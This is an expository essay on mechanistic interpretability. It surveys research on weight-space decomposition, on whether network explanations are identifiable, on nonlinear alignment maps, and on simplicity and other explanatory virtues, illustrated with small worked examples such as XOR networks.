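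The newer method does not, however, presuppose a division into attention heads. In the language model, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was the only query subcomponent in that layer whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. An analyst who counted heads would have found several parts here, each responsible for some of that attention.

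Both of these subcomponents are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens, so the method can find parts that are almost always in use. However, it needs some variation in use to tell parts apart. In the comments on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the method's authors concedes that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if they were all in use at every position.

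### Which inputs, and which features

The choice of inputs can also leave components undetermined. If (1, 1) is the only training input in the two-weight example, the components (3, 0) and (−1, 1) pass every test, and so do (0, 3) and (2, −2). In each pair, only the first component counts as important. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, explain that the same thing happens when researchers decompose a language model using only a few prompts. The components are arbitrary in directions that those prompts don't reach, so removing them has unpredictable effects on other text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) warns that if a decomposition uses only a small part of the model, training can write new computation into the unused components, which then no longer explain the original model.

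Vigouroux and Sharkey avoid this by also training on ordinary text and letting one leftover component per matrix absorb everything that the chosen prompts don't use. They found 248 subcomponents for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which a 12-layer model correctly completes with "np" and "pd". When they swapped the output directions within two selected pairs of subcomponents, the model completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", and its behaviour on most other text hardly changed. The subcomponents had not been trained to allow such swaps, so the result is good evidence that they take part in the computation, though short memorised phrases are an easy case.

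In the four-layer model, the same method found 1,638 subcomponents for CSS code, compared with 9,972 for the full range of text. Both counts are for the same network, so a component count means little unless we know which inputs it covers.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, doubt that the weights provide enough guidance for choosing among a matrix's many possible decompositions. They link each weight component to a feature in an SAE-like dictionary, so that the component is active exactly when the feature is. To test whether components have recognisable meanings, they showed a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For one matrix in Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time with their components and 20 per cent with those from the adversarial method, the same rate as guessing.

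This is a poor result for the adversarial method, but it may not reflect a flaw in the principle. In a similar test on their own, smaller model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that if they ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features. They also report that several settings need careful tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues dropped the safeguards that require components to add up to the weights and to survive removal in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their components may be easier to interpret, but the researchers again choose the dictionary size (36,864 entries for Gemma), and the method lacks the test that rules out a lookup table.

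### Rank is not simplicity

A rank-one component can still serve several purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups, and the eight matrices in each group add up to a matrix that also has rank one. A method that only minimised the number of active rank-one components could therefore return eight components, each combining eight circuits. They saw signs of the same problem in their language model, where some subcomponents apparently served two unrelated purposes.

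They added the penalty s log₂(1 + s) to break up such pieces. They justify it partly by arguing that a component the network uses often must have more precise weights, which take more bits to write down, but they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error. They have no principled general measure of computational simplicity, and they accept that their substitutes may fail in ways they haven't noticed. The choice of formula can change the answer even in the two-weight example. With the three inputs, s log₂(1 + s) gives the undivided network a lower penalty than the two components, 6 compared with 6.34. If the penalty were s² instead, the two components would have the lower penalty, 8 compared with 9.

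## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Even if researchers agreed on a formula for simplicity, several explanations of the same network might score equally well on it. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They choose a behaviour, set criteria for explaining it, and count the incompatible explanations that meet those criteria. Two explanations are incompatible if they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different parts of it.

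### Searching a small network exhaustively

A complete search is possible only in tiny networks. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The researchers looked for explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and tried two common interpretability strategies.

Their first strategy was to find circuits and then interpret them. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that always gave the right answer. To interpret a circuit, they divided each neuron's activations into a high range, which stands for 1, and a low range, which stands for 0. An interpretation is consistent if each neuron's value follows from the values of the neurons that feed into it.

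With the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, using a test called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, copy the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables, and paste them in while the network processes another input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues required an accuracy of 100 per cent.

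They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every intervention test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect placement. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

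Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

### What the rivals disagree about

Some of these explanations differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In one group of four, each neuron has the same boundary between 0 and 1 in all four interpretations, so its value on any given input is also the same in all four. Only the names of the gates differ. For example, one neuron reads from a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are 1) and a NOR gate (true only if both are 0). Since NAND is true whenever NOR is, "NAND or NOR" always has the same value as NAND. One interpretation therefore labels the neuron an OR gate, and another labels it a copy of its first input. Counting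 only the different sets of boundaries reduces the 24 interpretations to six.

Those six do disagree about what the neurons represent. A smaller network, made up for illustration, shows how this can happen. For inputs A and B, let

u = ReLU(A + B), v = ReLU(3 − 2A − 2B), output = 6 − 3u − 2v

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| one of each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

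If we put both boundaries at 0.5, u is an OR gate, v is a NAND gate, and the output is 1 when both are true. If we put them at 1.5 for u and 2 for v, u is an AND gate, v is a NOR gate, and the output is 1 when neither is true. Both readings use two gates and fit every input.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the OR–NAND reading from the AND–NOR reading. Suppose we run the network on the inputs 0 and 1, but replace u with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. OR is true in both cases, so the OR–NAND reading predicts that the output stays at 1. AND changes from false to true, so the AND–NOR reading predicts 0. The output is 6 − 6 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0 because it is below 0.5. Swaps can produce nine combinations of u and v. The AND–NOR reading is right for all nine, while the OR–NAND reading is right only for the three that occur without a swap.

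Consistency is therefore a weak criterion, and interventions would probably rule out many of the 45,543 interpretations. But the 159 placements had already passed their interventions, so even a stricter test can leave more than one explanation.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in the activations of groups of neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let the analyst first transform a layer's activations with any invertible function, which they call an alignment map. After the transformation, each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinate. To intervene, the analyst changes that coordinate and transforms the activations back.

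They prove that some alignment map matches any algorithm for a task to any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts of finite length are
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has room to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer
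- the network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them and look up the value of each variable. It puts these values in their own coordinates and keeps the information about the input in the spare ones. If a swap changes a variable, the coordinates form a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any activations, so we choose ones that lead to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

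Sutter and colleagues tested how easily they could find such maps. In one task, the network receives four vectors and decides whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. They compared three kinds of map: the original neurons, a rotation and a nonlinear map. With rotations, an algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones. With the nonlinear map, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. An analyst's conclusion about where the network stores the equalities can therefore depend on the kind of map. The nonlinear map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

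One algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step, did not fit with any map tested. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

Their second task used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly from the start. The untrained models can't perform the task, so the theorem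 doesn't cover them, and the maps must have learned the task themselves.

The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to think the model stores the variable linearly, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

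### Coined variables and new inputs

With an unrestricted alignment map, the analyst can define new variables so that the chosen algorithm fits, which moves the complexity from the algorithm into the definitions, much as coining Ξ can turn any set of laws into Ξ = 0. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, just as Lewis's natural properties exclude "everything is F", but the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

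The parallel with grue is limited because an analyst can run a network on a new input at any time, or give a neuron a value that no input has produced, whereas nobody can examine an emerald after t until t arrives. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that had not appeared in its training data and found that its accuracy was low. The map had passed every test on the old names, but apparently it had depended on those particular names.

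An experiment can distinguish two explanations of a network if and only if they predict different results for some possible run. Researchers can try every run of an XOR network with four inputs, but a language model has far too many possible texts and interventions to test them all, so two explanations might differ in a case that nobody ever tries.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

Some theorems guarantee a unique decomposition. The best known is about independent component analysis. Suppose a vector of activations is h = As, where s is a vector of hidden variables and A is an invertible matrix. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that if the hidden variables are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian, the distribution of h determines A, apart from the order and scale of its columns.

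For example, let s₁ and s₂ each be 1 or −1, decided by separate coin tosses. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Whenever one of these is √2 or −√2, the other is 0, so they are not independent. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, apart from reordering them or flipping their signs. If s₁ and s₂ were instead independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, every rotation would give independent coordinates, so we could not identify the original axes from the data.

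The assumption of independence is thus the reason to prefer one basis. Whether it holds in a network is an empirical question, and many features are not independent. For example, any word with the feature "is the word 'short'" also has the feature "starts with S". Linearity also matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a result by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that no method can, in general, recover the underlying factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about their structure.

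Sparsity can also make a description unique. Suppose any 2m directions in a dictionary are linearly independent. Then no activation has two different exact descriptions with at most m active directions each, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2m directions that equals zero, which linear independence rules out. In a space of 768 dimensions, almost any dictionary meets this condition for m = 384, far more directions than an SAE normally uses to describe one activation.

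But a dictionary with a regular structure may fail it. In the dictionary of nine colour–shape combinations, "blue square" plus "red circle" gives the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square". An input containing either pair therefore has two descriptions of the same length. The argument also assumes an exact reconstruction and a given dictionary, whereas SAEs leave some error and learn different dictionaries from different random seeds.

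In each case the decomposition is unique only among the descriptions that the assumptions allow. Likewise, the neuron axes of a ReLU layer are unique among linear changes of coordinates but not among all the maps that Sutter and colleagues consider.

### The case for real mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises well contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. This explanation consists of the representations and computations that the network learned in training. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its steps match the network's activations at each layer as well as the network's outputs.

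Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If scientific theories were far from the truth, it would be a miracle that they keep making accurate new predictions, so successful theories are probably roughly true and the things they posit are probably real. They apply this argument both to networks and to explanations of networks. A network that predicts new data well has probably captured real structure in the world, and an explanation that predicts the network's activations and the effects of interventions has probably captured the network's mechanism.

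This is a good reason to think that a successful explanation is more than a story that happens to fit. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, and the argument does not establish this. All 159 placements in the XOR network succeeded, although many are incompatible with each other.

A defender of real mechanisms can reply that four inputs provide little evidence, and that more demanding tests would rule out more rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's activations, or to include a causal reason for leaving some out. They add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

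A mechanism can also be real without recurring in other networks. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out in *Representation biases* (2025) that the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation. But a network can draw its intermediate boundaries for XOR in several ways, and each discards different information, so we can't fully convert one representation into another. Two networks could therefore have different mechanisms for XOR, even if each network's mechanism is definite.

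A mechanism can also be hard to see in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that computed an easy linear feature and a hard nonlinear one equally reliably. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over half of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent. An analyst who kept only the directions with the most variance would find the easy feature and might well miss the hard one.

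### Explanations for a purpose

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which have different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

A dispute about interventions shows how the purpose of an explanation can matter. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activations along some direction can alter a network's behaviour through a normally dormant pathway, which would give a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that researchers can still use the resulting explanation to predict and manipulate the behaviour. According to Méloux and colleagues, the dispute is resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

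Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this view, although they believe in ur-explanations. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that we must also choose how to measure precision. The number of components can depend on this choice, as it did when the best size for an SAE's dictionary depended on how much error we would accept. Somebody who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate larger errors than somebody who has to guarantee that it is safe.

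But if two explanations disagree about what will happen when we remove a neuron, at least one of them is wrong, whatever we want to use it for. Safety work often depends on predictions about situations that nobody has tested, where an explanation that relies on a dormant pathway may fail. It therefore seems best to choose the level of detail based on our purpose and use experiments to determine which explanations are accurate.

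### Simplicity for a particular interpreter

An explanation that is short for one person can be long for another who lacks the relevant concepts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, which appeared in May 2026, separate this part of the cost from the rest. They define the compositional description length of an explanation as

L = L_rep + L_int, where L_rep = L(D) + Σ L(f)

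L(D) is the number of bits needed to describe how the model's parts are connected, and L(f) is the number needed to describe what the part f computes. L_int is the number needed to explain what the parts do in terms the interpreter understands. Gauderis and colleagues call L_rep objective and L_int subjective. They prove that L_rep + L_int is an upper bound on the length of the shortest way to write the explanation, because anyone who has the parts, their connections and the instructions for interpreting them can work out the explanation.

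Their example is a linear model that takes 64 features as input and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in a diagram of the model.

| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | L_rep in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
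| Animal and colour parts that share nothing | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Separating the two parts completely saves 80 bits. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, such a change improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to L_int. The separate parts in this example should be no harder to understand, but in other cases a method might save bits by replacing parts that match familiar concepts with parts that don't.

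The split makes it clearer what two researchers disagree about, but L_rep is less objective than the name suggests. It measures the model without using an interpreter's concepts, but the result still depends on the code. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would be the shortest description, at 2,288 bits compared with 2,320 for the separate parts. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their code is naive.

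The shortest description may also leave out steps that the network performs. In the last row of the table, the animal part turns 32 features into four intermediate numbers and then into two scores. Because the model is linear, multiplying the two matrices would replace 136 weights with 64 and reduce the total to 1,136 bits. The outputs would stay the same, but the explanation would no longer include the four intermediate numbers.

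Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret, instead of measuring L_int directly. With such a code, every compression that preserves the model's behaviour also improves the explanation, but only because we have assumed that the code tracks what people understand. They base this choice on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such a system.

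Even if simplicity depends on the interpreter, it isn't arbitrary. If two interpreters can learn each other's concepts, the number of bits needed to teach those concepts limits how much they can disagree about simplicity, as in the invariance theorem and Wheeler's treatment of translation.

### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi open *Evaluating Explanations* with a disagreement about a real network. Teams led by Bilal Chughtai and Dashiell Stander analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. To help choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list more than ten explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is only one of them, and they point out that different measures of it can rank explanations differently.

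An explanation's fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data that were not available when it was proposed. The map that failed on new names was accurate on the old data but not fruitful. Translating an explanation into another vocabulary doesn't change the probabilities it assigns, so fruitfulness doesn't depend on the language of description.

The same is true of co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation connects several observations:

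co-explanation = log₂ [P(all the data) / product of P(each observation)]

where every probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose that two experiments always give the same result, and that each possible result is equally likely. An explanation that treats them as unrelated gives the observed pair a probability of 1/4, so its co-explanation is 0. One that traces both results to the same variable gives the pair a probability of 1/2, and its co-explanation is log₂ (0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

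Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit increases

log (accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data already at hand. If we can keep improving an explanation by adding exceptions, it is easy to vary. But whether an exception is worth adding depends on how many bits it takes to write down, so this virtue depends on the language again.

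These virtues can settle many disputes without a count of components. But if two explanations give the same probability to every possible observation and intervention, they have the same accuracy, fruitfulness and co-explanation. We would then have to choose between them by complexity, which requires fixing a vocabulary first.
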